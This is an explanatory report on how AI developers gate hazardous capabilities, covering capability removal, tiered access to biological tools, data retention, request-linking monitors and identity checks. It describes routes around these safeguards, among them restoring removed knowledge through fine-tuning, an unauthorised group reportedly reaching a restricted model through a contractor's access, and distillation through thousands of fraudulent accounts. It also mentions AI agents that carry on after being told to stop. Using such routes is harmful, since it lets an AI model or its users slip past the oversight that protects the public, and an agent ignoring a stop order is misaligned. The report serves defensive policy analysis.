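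The modules would not quite end scanning. The company would still learn whether each request from every user touched a restricted category, though this is far less than a transcript would reveal, and no classifier would have to interpret the user's words. Wybitul also wants the system to answer in uncertain cases and turn on extra logging, which would bring back retention for some people who have done nothing wrong.

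### Can a company really remove a capability?

If the hazardous knowledge has been removed from the model, a company can stop scanning the public's conversations for that subject, and stop retaining, linking and having people review them for that purpose. Stopping would be reckless if the knowledge is only hidden.

Removing knowledge from a model after training has a poor record. Wybitul notes that capabilities are hard to define, trace to particular training data, or remove without side effects. Many unlearning methods hide the knowledge without removing it.

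Leaving hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start has worked better than suppressing it after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. They then tried to teach the knowledge back, with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models whose knowledge had been suppressed after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

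That is a harsher test than a public service would face, since ordinary users can't retrain the model they are talking to. Business customers sometimes can, because developers sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own data. The 2024 proposal warned that customers might restore the missing knowledge this way, and suggested limiting fine-tuning of powerful models to large corporate contracts.

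Later experiments give some support to one half of Wybitul's idea, though they did not test the permission check. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and found that filtering individual tokens damaged other abilities less than filtering whole documents, and that filtering became more effective as models grew. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of gradient routing on a model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. This worked better than filtering when some of the training text was mislabeled. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took seven times as many training steps as after a standard unlearning method.

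All of these models are almost certainly far smaller than those Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and a subject such as biology connects to much else that a large model learns. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had fetched it.

### A specialised tool with its own gate

Some hazardous capabilities belong to separate tools that most people never use. Biological AI tools, for example, are trained on biological data, and scientists use them to predict how a protein folds or to design a new one. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which sorts these tools into four levels of risk and sets conditions for who should get access at each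 level. The conditions also depend on whether the user downloads the whole model or sends requests to a copy that the developer hosts.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted copy, with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
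| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at level 1. A large general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in the laboratory would be at level 2. Level 3 might include a model that redesigns one harmless virus used in gene therapy to escape patients' existing immunity, provided the model probably wouldn't work for other viruses. A model that a developer trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments would be at level 4. A developer should consider a higher level if the tool uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms.

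The checks get stricter as the risk rises. Level 2 requires only an automated check of an email address or phone number and a plausible institutional affiliation. At level 3, the developer might hold a video call or look at government identification, and check for publications or another link to the scientific community. For a specific project at level 4, the developer would ask for grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or contact a colleague who knows about the work. That last check comes closer to verifying purpose than most of what OpenAI and Anthropic ask for, because someone else has to confirm the applicant's account.

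This design removes all four monitoring steps for everyone who doesn't use the tool. A developer doesn't need to read anyone's chatbot conversations to protect a protein-design program that has its own login. People who use a hosted copy should expect oversight. Carter and Butchello suggest counting queries and looking for unusual patterns, screening inputs for features of dangerous pathogens, and following up with the user when something looks wrong. A few of the people they consulted raised the possibility of links to law enforcement.

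The table also shows a tradeoff between checking people and monitoring them. At every level above the first, users who accept oversight face fewer requirements. Anyone can use a hosted copy of a level 2 tool without an identity check, because the developer can see the requests. To download the same tool, they must identify themselves, and after that nobody can monitor how they use it. At level 4, the developer gives up all monitoring of how a user runs a dangerous tool in return for a more thorough check of the person and the project. Verification therefore replaces monitoring for the people with the most hazardous access.

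Few other capabilities can be separated this easily. Hacking skill comes with programming skill in models that millions of people use every day, so there is no separate tool to restrict. Carter and Butchello also wrote mainly about tools for scientists, and general models are starting to do the same work.

### How many requests would a company have to scan?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 500 million users who send 1 billion requests a day. It has approved 20,000 of them to use a hazardous capability, and they each send 50 requests a day to it, or 1 million in total. If everyone uses one filtered model, the company scans all 1 billion requests, but if the public model lacks the capability, the company needs to scan only the 1 million sent to the gated endpoint.

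Staff can't read every request, so suppose they read the most suspicious 0.1%, as in the 2024 proposal, and each reviewer reads 200 a day.

| | One filtered model | Public model without the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Requests scanned a day | 1 billion | 1 million |
| People whose requests are scanned | 500 million | 20,000 |
| Requests that staff read a day | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 5,000 | 5 |

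In practice, a company with a filtered model would not hire 5,000 reviewers. It would read a much smaller share or leave more decisions to software, and a competent attacker would be more likely to go unread. Five people could get to know the gated endpoint's customers and recognise an odd request from a laboratory whose work they knew. A specialised tool would need a similar number of reviewers, depending on how many scientists used it.

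When someone gets past a filter, the stored requests may reveal it afterwards, and the company can fix the filter. Without scanning, if a public model retained more biology than its developer believed, nobody would be checking conversations for signs of the problem. The company would have to find it before release by testing the model thoroughly, and would be wise to repeat the tests when it gave the model new tools.

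### Could a clever model work out what it was never taught?

Such tests are harder to pass if a model can work out knowledge that its developer left out. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The viruses were unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Without explicit training for the task, Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins. Anthropic gave this result as one reason for filtering biology so broadly.

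The result suggests that controlling only the specialised tools may not be enough. Carter and Butchello's example of a level 3 tool is a model that redesigns this same kind of virus, and a general model can now do a simple part of that work. The harder parts may still need the specialised tool, since Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest trait to predict in this setting. But a general model can also operate such tools. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 chose and ran protein-design software without human help and matched or beat skilled operators. Access to such a model weakens any gate that relies on the tools being hard to use without expertise.

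The evidence is less direct for a model with the biology removed. Mythos had learned biology in the ordinary way, and Anthropic attributes its success to "biological reasoning", so the test doesn't show what an equally clever model could do without that background. Many biological facts come from experiments, and reasoning alone can't reveal how a particular mutation behaves if nobody has measured anything like it. Carter and Butchello describe data as a key bottleneck for biological tools, especially for work on pathogens.

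However, many experimental results are in published papers, so the finding by O'Brien and colleagues matters here. A user could paste papers into the prompt or let the model search for them, and a model that reasons well would make good use of them. The company could stop its search tool from opening certain documents, which means inspecting documents rather than users. But to stop people from pasting text, it would have to go back to scanning prompts.

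An attacker who knows which papers to paste already has some expertise. The novices whom the 2024 proposal had in mind would have to find the right papers themselves, because the model would lack the biology needed to recommend them. Removal would therefore still keep out many of the people a filter is meant to stop, and a smaller share of skilled attackers. How long that protection lasts depends on how quickly models' general reasoning improves, and it has improved a great deal since O'Brien and colleagues ran their tests. A company that chose this design in 2026 would have to test whether each new model still lacked the removed knowledge.

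### What else companies scan for

A company that removed biology from its public model would still have other reasons to scan what people send it. Companies look for fraud and for child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI scans for even under zero data retention. Anthropic scans for distillation, which an unverified customer could attempt on any model worth copying. The public model could still write code, so the company would also want to scan for cyberattacks. In the worked example, the billion requests would still pass through some scanner.

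Given this objection, a company can't promise that nobody will scan the public's requests. The narrower claim that it can scan for fewer things and keep less data holds up better. Checking images for known abuse material doesn't require interpreting a conversation about a patient or an unpublished drug, and a company can often detect payment fraud from the account and the card. Distillation and cyberattacks are harder to detect because the evidence may be spread over many requests and accounts, so the company would have the same reasons to retain and link requests that it has now.

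Anthropic's retention rule covered all traffic to models at or above a certain capability level, whatever the subject. Removing biology from Fable would not have exempted anyone from the rule. Anthropic would still have kept an accountant's conversations for 30 days because the same model could also attack a network.

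## Are verified users watched less?

Anthropic's retention rule makes no exception for users whose identity it has verified. By default, the company stores what a vetted penetration tester types into Mythos, just as it stores what an accountant types into Fable.

OpenAI tells applicants to Daybreak that approval does not include zero data retention, which customers have to arrange separately. At both companies, passing the check gets someone fewer refusals but no extra privacy.

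### What changed in June 2026

The 30-day rule took effect on 9 June and applies to what Anthropic calls Covered Models, meaning Mythos-class models and any later ones of similar ability that it designates. As of early December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos as Covered Models.

The rule didn't change data retention for consumers, since Anthropic already stored conversations on its Free, Pro and Max plans. It affected companies that had negotiated zero data retention. They can turn on retention for one workspace and keep zero data retention in the others, but requests to Fable from a workspace without retention fail with an error. When customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, Amazon or Google stores the text instead of Anthropic.

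Anthropic's reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests, and OpenAI agrees. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools would notice an intruder. Each question is ordinary, but together they might reveal a cyberattack.

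They might also reveal a penetration tester, who would ask the same questions in the same order. So for an approved tester, the pattern Houze describes is nearly useless as a warning. Software monitoring that account has to look for other signs, such as an unusual target or a sudden change in habits that suggests a stolen password.

The rule does limit who can read the stored text. Anthropic's staff have no access by default, and an approved reviewer can open a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

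Anthropic can keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session much longer, for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. This probably affects vetted specialists more than anyone else. A malware analyst presumably sets off more flags than an accountant, so more of the analyst's harmless work may stay on file.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention. In September, Anthropic partly relented and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until it had a replacement ready.

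That temporary exemption named only the Fable models, not Mythos, so verified users were watched more than some unverified ones. A customer could have strict filters without storage or looser filters with storage, but needed Anthropic's express permission to have looser filters without storage.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed its answer, Private Safety Processing, the linking system that leaves the text in the customer's storage and shows OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of an alert. The software looks for repeated attempts to get round the safeguards, accounts acting together, threats disguised as routine research, and AI agents that carry on after being told to stop. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. If OpenAI takes action, the customer may send it the text to appeal.

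OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

OpenAI can restrict an account based on a category and a severity score, without anyone there having read the conversation. If the software is wrong, a hospital may have to choose between losing access and handing over the notes it wanted to protect. Appealing ought to be easier for a customer whose purpose OpenAI has already checked, because OpenAI would have evidence besides the transcript to weigh against the alert. The preview doesn't mention this possibility.

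It also doesn't specify the system's error rate, how long a customer must keep its data, or whose computers run the analysis. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August that, until OpenAI released technical details, outsiders could not check its central claim that software traces patterns while nobody at the company reads them. OpenAI promised a white paper in September and now cites one in its data terms.

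A white paper is still the company's own account. Outsiders could get better evidence from confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data hidden even from whoever operates the machine, and remote attestation, in which the machine proves cryptographically which software it is running. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, recommends both in *Improving Safety with Privacy* and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Updates are difficult because a proof covers one version of the software, and a company trying to keep up with attackers will want to change its detectors often.

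By November OpenAI's terms listed zero data retention both with and without Private Safety Processing. They also describe a less private arrangement. After written notice, OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer and store that customer's text in encrypted logs on its own servers. People at OpenAI may read it only if the law requires them to. The software may keep a sample of requests as well as flagged ones, so OpenAI may store text that was never flagged.

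Verified cyber users have the fewest choices. If requests to GPT-6 Cyber fail under zero data retention, OpenAI tells organisations to check that Private Safety Processing is set up, along with the list of internet addresses they may connect from. So organisations that want to avoid storage at OpenAI have to accept linking when they use this model. The customers OpenAI has examined most closely are monitored more than businesses that use an ordinary model under plain zero data retention.

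### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic designed its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. These customers mostly accepted the case for monitoring, and many already monitor their own employees for insider threats. But they objected to having another company hold their data and to outsiders reading it. Anthropic heard from firms that handle legally privileged documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, all subject to rules that limit who may see them.

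The system has three options that customers can turn on separately. They can keep the monitored data in their own cloud account, encrypt it with their own keys, and have software do all of Anthropic's reviewing. If a customer chooses only the first, Anthropic's reviewers would presumably still see some of its data.

With everything turned on, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the customer's traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. It sends the flags to the customer, whose staff handle them from there.

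Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn, and by early December its documentation listed it as one of three arrangements for businesses. Customers who use it can't submit large batches of requests for later processing or run agents on Anthropic's hosted service. With the newest models, customers who hold their own encryption keys also lose the feature that makes Claude answer in a fixed data format. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

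The September announcement leaves out what Anthropic learns when a session is flagged. OpenAI said it would receive a category and a severity, and could act on them. Anthropic said only that flags go to the customer and that its employees don't need to review them. In its documentation, Anthropic still reserves the right to keep flagged sessions under any arrangement, and doesn't explain how that fits a design where the customer holds the data.

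Leaving the customer in charge makes sense for a bank with a large security team and its own regulators, but less sense for a ten-person company that nobody else supervises. A company set up to misuse the model would simply learn that Anthropic's software had flagged it.

| Arrangement | Where the text stays | Software links requests? | Who may read flagged text | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
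| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The text itself |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer's cloud account | Yes | The customer's staff | Not stated |
| OpenAI, plain zero data retention | Nowhere | No | Nobody | Alerts about single requests |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | Yes | The customer's staff | Category and severity |
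| OpenAI, storage on its own servers with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, encrypted | Yes | Nobody, unless the law requires it | Category and severity |

The exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse applies to all three OpenAI rows. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even with zero data retention.

These arrangements move two of the four monitoring steps, retention and human review, to the customer's side and leave scanning and linking in place. Customers qualify because they are organisations that can store data and investigate alerts. This is a kind of trust based on who someone is, and it reduces what the AI company sees. But it goes to institutions, mostly large ones, and an individual who has shown Anthropic a passport gets nothing comparable.

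### A proposal from biology

The most detailed academic proposal, *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, February 2026), also relies on institutions. It describes a banking-style system for AI tools that design proteins and other biological sequences. Software can compare a new sequence with known pathogens, but it can't reliably predict whether something unlike any known pathogen would be harmful. Feldman, Feldman and Anton therefore argue that the company or laboratory hosting a tool should also ask whether it trusts the person using it.

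Their system has three layers.

1. Researchers apply through their university, hospital or company, which confirms who they are and vouches for the project. The host keeps a list of institutions whose word it accepts. It also turns away anyone on a government sanctions list or with a conviction under biological weapons laws.
2. Software screens the tool's outputs for resemblance to known pathogens or hazardous functions. The host can freeze a flagged output and ask about it.
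3. The host follows each user's activity over time. Once enough warning signs have accumulated, a person reviews the case, and only a person can suspend someone.

If a researcher's outputs resemble viral proteins, a reviewer would let the work continue if the researcher had said they were developing an influenza vaccine. The reviewer would ask for an explanation if the researcher had said they were studying mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy.

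An institution that keeps vouching for the wrong people could lose access for all its staff, so it has a reason to be careful. Hosts would also share lists of banned users so that they couldn't move to another tool. The US already handles dangerous pathogens in a similar way. Federal law lists the agents and bars certain people from working with them, while each laboratory decides which of its own staff get access.

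In February, the proposal's abstract described a framework that "shifts governance from content inspection to user verification and monitoring". When a journal published the paper in April, Feldman and colleagues wrote instead of "supplementing content inspection with complementary layers of user verification and monitoring". The February abstract had oversold the design, since the second of its three layers inspects content. The layers stayed the same, and in both versions Feldman and colleagues argue that identity checks alone miss gradual misuse and that monitoring can't trace misuse to anyone without identities.

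The April version also acknowledges more of the work involved. Judging whether an output fits someone's research may take considerable expertise, so the host and the researcher's institution should assess difficult cases together where possible. Small companies without a biosafety committee could ask a larger institution to sponsor them or pay an outside body to vet them.

Nobody has tested the system, and it would be hard to extend it to chatbots. Feldman and colleagues contrast biological design tools, which few people outside institutions need, with general-purpose chatbots. A protein sequence also reveals far less about its author than a month of conversation does.

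Their idea of comparing activity with a declared purpose would carry over, though. Without information about the user, a classifier has to assess whether a request is dangerous, but with a verified purpose on file, it only has to check whether the request fits that purpose. Banks use a customer's expected transactions in the same way, and Carter and Butchello likewise call managed access a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool. In all of these designs, the identity check makes monitoring more accurate but doesn't replace it.

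### What the banks' record shows

The February version of *Know Your Scientist* calls the banking system "a proven model". Banks are the longest test of whether checking customers lets an institution stop watching them, and so far it hasn't. They still monitor transactions, and when one looks wrong, they file a suspicious activity report with the government.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Their software produced about 16 million alerts in one year, and the banks filed some 640,000 reports based on those alerts, or one for every 25. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

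The system appears to stop very little criminal money. In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of laundered money, probably around 0.2%. Pol's *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020) estimates that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

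These figures are uncertain because nobody knows how much criminal money there is to find. They also count only money, but a report may help convict a fraudster whose money is gone, and the checks may deter criminals from opening accounts. The 4% figure probably understates how useful the reports are, since investigators can search them without contacting the bank. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020, more than 72% of their staff said they had used bank reports in investigations.

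Even on a generous reading of the evidence, most laundered money gets through a financial system that checks every customer's identity and monitors their payments. Criminals can pass the identity check by using front companies or other people's names, and their payments can look like ordinary business. An AI company should expect people determined to get around its safeguards to have real documents too.

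Banking's record is a poor guide to how well a small gated tier would work. A large bank monitors millions of customers, whereas a company with a few thousand approved organisations could learn what each of them does. But banking can tolerate failures that biology may not. Police who discover a laundering scheme after two years can still make arrests and recover some of the money, whereas discovering that late that an approved user had designed a pathogen would be of little help.

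### Could checks justify less monitoring?

So far, companies have added verification on top of monitoring. The case for cutting back on monitoring is stronger than that history suggests, as a small calculation with invented figures shows.

The better an identity check keeps out bad users, the larger the share of monitoring flags that are for honest ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a gated tier and 10 of them mean harm. The monitoring software catches half of the bad users and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If the company let everyone in, the software would flag about 5 bad users and 100 honest ones, so roughly one flag in 21 would be correct. If the identity check kept out 9 of the 10 bad users, the software would still flag about 100 honest people but on average only half a bad user, so about one flag in 200 would be correct.

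A company could respond by comparing each user's requests with their declared purpose. If that cut the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1%, only about 10 honest people would be flagged, and one flag in 21 would again be real. The company would read a tenth as many conversations and catch just as many attackers.

The objection is that an approved user can do more damage, and with the filters loosened, monitoring may be the only defence left. This is probably the main reason OpenAI attaches linking to GPT-6 Cyber. The objection applies more strongly to biology than to malware analysis.

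The case for monitoring verified users less is therefore strongest where approval unlocks the least, as in Anthropic's lowest cyber tier. A developer could reasonably store less of those users' text, or have their employers review the flags, while keeping full monitoring for higher tiers.

An AI company could also monitor how much verified users use its models instead of what they write. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed in-depth checks on cloud customers who buy enough computing power to train powerful models, and a requirement that providers report high-risk customers. The amount a customer buys triggers the checks, so the provider doesn't have to read anyone's data to decide whom to check. Similarly, an AI company could notice that an approved laboratory had sent fifty times its usual number of requests,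 or logged in from an unfamiliar country, before reading any prompts. But this would miss an attacker who needed only a few good answers.

Anthropic didn't explain in its announcements why it chose 30 days. It could settle part of the question with data it already has, by counting how many of the real cases of misuse it has found among approved users would have been caught with seven days of storage. If nearly all of them would have been, it could delete verified users' conversations three weeks sooner.

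## What if an approved user, or a thief using their account, is the danger?

An approved account can end up serving an attacker in four ways:

- An approved person has bad intent, either from the start or because something changes later.
- An approved person lets someone else use their access, perhaps as a favour or for money.
- A thief gets into an approved person's account.
- An applicant gets in under a false identity, or through a front organisation that exists to look legitimate.

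Identity proofing mainly addresses false applicants. In the other three cases the company has the right name on file, which helps investigators afterwards but doesn't stop the misuse.

| Failure | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|
| Approved person with bad intent | Limits on what approval unlocks; colleagues who notice; review of what the person asks for | Identity proofing; login security |
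| Lent access | Bans on sharing; limits on numbers; devices the employer controls | Identity proofing; a hardware key that its owner can hand over |
| Stolen account | Hardware keys; short-lived credentials; restrictions on where requests come from; alerts about unusual activity | Background checks; evidence of purpose |
| False identity or front organisation | Identity proofing; independent evidence of past work; checks on who is behind an organisation | Login security, which protects an impostor's account as well as anyone else's |

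### The anthrax letters

The best-known case against a vetted insider comes from American biodefence. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which laboratories use for research, so the FBI looked for someone with laboratory access.

Investigators spent years pursuing the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2008 the government cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. By then the FBI had turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the same institute who worked on anthrax vaccines, held a security clearance and had helped the FBI examine powder from one of the anthrax letters. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors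 were preparing charges. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone, but no court tested that conclusion.

Part of the case against Ivins was genetic. The FBI found four distinctive variants among the spores in the letters and looked for them in about 1,000 samples of the Ames strain gathered from laboratories. Only eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to one flask in Ivins's care. In February 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which had reviewed the work at the FBI's request, reported that this evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The committee thought the FBI had not done enough to rule out the same variants arising separately in another culture.

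The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and prosecutors also relied on other evidence, such as the unusual hours he spent alone in the laboratory before the letters were mailed. Even if prosecutors had the wrong person, the attacker most likely got the spores, or the culture that produced them, from a laboratory, so someone's legitimate access was probably misused or poorly protected.

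### What screening changed, and what it would have missed

In 2001, a US laboratory had to register with the government to ship or receive certain dangerous pathogens, but not to keep them. Congress closed that gap in 2002. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must now register to hold any pathogen or toxin on a government list, and the FBI must complete a security risk assessment of each person before they may work with one.

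For the assessment, applicants submit fingerprints and personal details, and the FBI searches its databases for facts that legally disqualify them. These include a conviction for a serious crime, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution, a dishonourable discharge from the military and links to terrorism. The FBI has run tens of thousands of these assessments since 2003 and has rejected very few people, probably under 1%. Some unsuitable people presumably never apply because they know they would fail, so the rejection rate understates the effect of the assessments. But the search can't identify a dangerous person who has no disqualifying record.

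It would not have found Ivins, who kept his access for years after the assessments began. He had no criminal record, and he had sought psychiatric treatment voluntarily. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records with a court's permission and reported in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from his security clearance. It added that the Army could have learned of this before the attacks, because he had authorised the release of his records. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. Most people with a psychiatric history are not dangerous, and a rule that excluded them would turn away honest scientists and discourage others from getting help.

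The government tightened the screening after it accused Ivins. In 2009 its biosecurity advisers recommended against a national reliability programme, partly because they saw little evidence that such programmes could predict who would do harm. Narrower rules issued in 2012 created a top tier of the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and required laboratories to assess each person's suitability before and throughout their access to these agents. Staff must have a way to report concerns about themselves or their colleagues. The rules also cut the life of an FBI approval from five years to three.

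Much of this depends on coworkers of the person with access. But someone can misuse an AI model alone at home, without any vial going missing.

### Asking employers to watch their own staff

OpenAI's biology programme similarly relies on employers. In the application form, organisations commit to reporting channels for misconduct, such as anonymous tips, and to basic controls on insider risk. These include periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and dividing privileged tasks so that no one person controls all of them. Organisations must also name someone to lead on insider threats and oversee use of the programme.

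A customer that suspects unauthorised access, misuse or a breach of the terms has 24 hours to tell OpenAI. That is quick enough to help when someone notices that an account has been stolen. But the deadline applies only once the customer suspects something, and a careful insider may never arouse suspicion. The terms also suit a university or drug company better than a start-up, where the person responsible for insider threats may be the founder who applied for access.

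The background checks that firms attest to in Anthropic's two higher cyber tiers have the same weakness as the FBI's assessment, since they cover only a person's past.

A company can also limit how much damage an insider could do. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a set of 542 test questions written by specialists, propose three levels of access to biological knowledge:

- 144 questions that a model should answer for anyone;
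- 149 on dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses, that it should answer only for verified scientists;
- 249 on the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens.

Even verified scientists would not get answers to the most dangerous questions. Those answers would be available only to biosecurity specialists who had passed more in-depth vetting and were testing what a model can still do after its developer has added safeguards. A malicious virologist who passed the ordinary check would therefore gain much less than one given an unfiltered model.

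Marshall and colleagues also tag questions about pathogens on the government's select agent list. A company could use such a tag to limit answers about a listed virus to people whose laboratory has registered to hold it, relying on the FBI's assessment instead of doing its own. The company would need a way to confirm the registration. The restriction would also shut out scientists who study the virus only on a computer and so have no reason to register.

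### When an approved person lets others in

Both companies forbid customers to lend access. OpenAI bans sharing Daybreak as well as reselling it. Anthropic tells companies that use outside testers to have the testing firm apply for itself. Anthropic's lowest tier is looser. On the Team plan for smaller groups, approval covers every user in the organisation, and administrators can't limit it to the security staff.

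Checking applicants can do little about this danger, as one reported incident shows. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to selected companies. Bloomberg relied on documentation and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Next Web reports that the group supported its claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

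Bloomberg reported that one member of a group that gained access to Anthropic's AI model Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The group reportedly combined that person's access with leaked information about how Anthropic names and stores its models. It had used Mythos continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published.

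Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond them. The demonstration is good evidence that outsiders used the model, but the account of how they did it is less certain. If that account is right, the contractor's employee had legitimate access to something, and the failure lay in what that access opened and who else used it. Anthropic's wording suggests that the company may have learned of the problem from reporters rather than from its own monitoring.

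David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports this. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in each year, the chance that at least one does so is about 7% among 75 people, the limit for an organisation in Anthropic's middle tier, and about 86% among 2,000 people.

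However, the limit applies to each organisation. If 150 organisations had 75 people each, that would be 11,250 people, and a leak somewhere would be almost certain. The limit mostly helps after a leak, because an employer can find the source more easily among 75 people than among thousands.

Lindner went further and said that if a random online forum had the model, China must already have it. That is a guess with no direct support in the reporting.

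### What a hardware key proves

Thieves can trick people into typing a password, or a code sent by text message, into a fake website. A hardware key is a small device that prevents this by storing a secret that never leaves it. When someone registers the key, the website stores a matching public code that can check the device's signatures but can't produce them. At each login, the website sends a new random number, the device signs it with the secret, and the website checks the signature. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake site won't work on the real site.

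Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't comply can keep using ChatGPT, but only with the public's level of access. Members can use any compatible key. OpenAI's identity check also uses signals such as the condition of the user's device.

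A successful login therefore proves that whoever is logging in has the device that the approved person registered, and usually that they know its PIN. It doesn't prove that they are the approved person, since an owner can give both to somebody else. It also doesn't prove that the computer is free of malicious software, which might act under the owner's name after a legitimate login. A hardware key can't detect its owner's intentions, so it will work normally for a malicious insider.

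Programs need access too, and many use an API key, a long string of characters that the program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the string can use it. In Anthropic's lowest cyber tier, organisations currently have to replace these keys at least every seven days. If a thief steals a key at a random point in a seven-day life, it will work for another three and a half days on average. Replacing keys this often would disrupt a long campaign, but a thief who needed only a few answers would have enough time.

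On 15 December 2026 Anthropic will stop accepting API keys in its lowest tier and will require phishing-resistant logins. It recommends giving a program a temporary pass once it proves that it is running in the customer's own cloud account, so there is no long-lived key to steal. For the higher tiers, Anthropic tells organisations in one place to replace API keys every seven days and in another to turn them off. The stricter version seems more likely, since it would be odd to allow API keys in the higher tiers while banning them in the lowest.

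OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered, so a stolen key doesn't work from anywhere else. This doesn't stop a thief who has already broken into the customer's network. OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security setup before it turns the model on. Anthropic enforces some of its rules through software, which keeps a workspace inactive if its key settings are wrong, but it has to rely on the organisation's statement that staff use devices their employer controls.

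### False applicants

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. By Anthropic's count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and that the three companies used commercial resellers that spread their traffic over large networks of accounts.

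These accounts were on the ordinary service. Requiring a passport and a live selfie for each would have made the operation much harder, because the resellers would have needed thousands of willing people or convincing forgeries. Identity proofing works well against large numbers of fake accounts, but someone who wants a hazardous capability may need only one account, and can put far more effort into making it look genuine.

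Evidence of past work is a better obstacle to an applicant who intends harm. A determined government could build the kind of record that Anthropic accepts from small testing firms, but an impatient criminal probably wouldn't. Contract terms are a weaker obstacle, because a front organisation can close when it gets caught.

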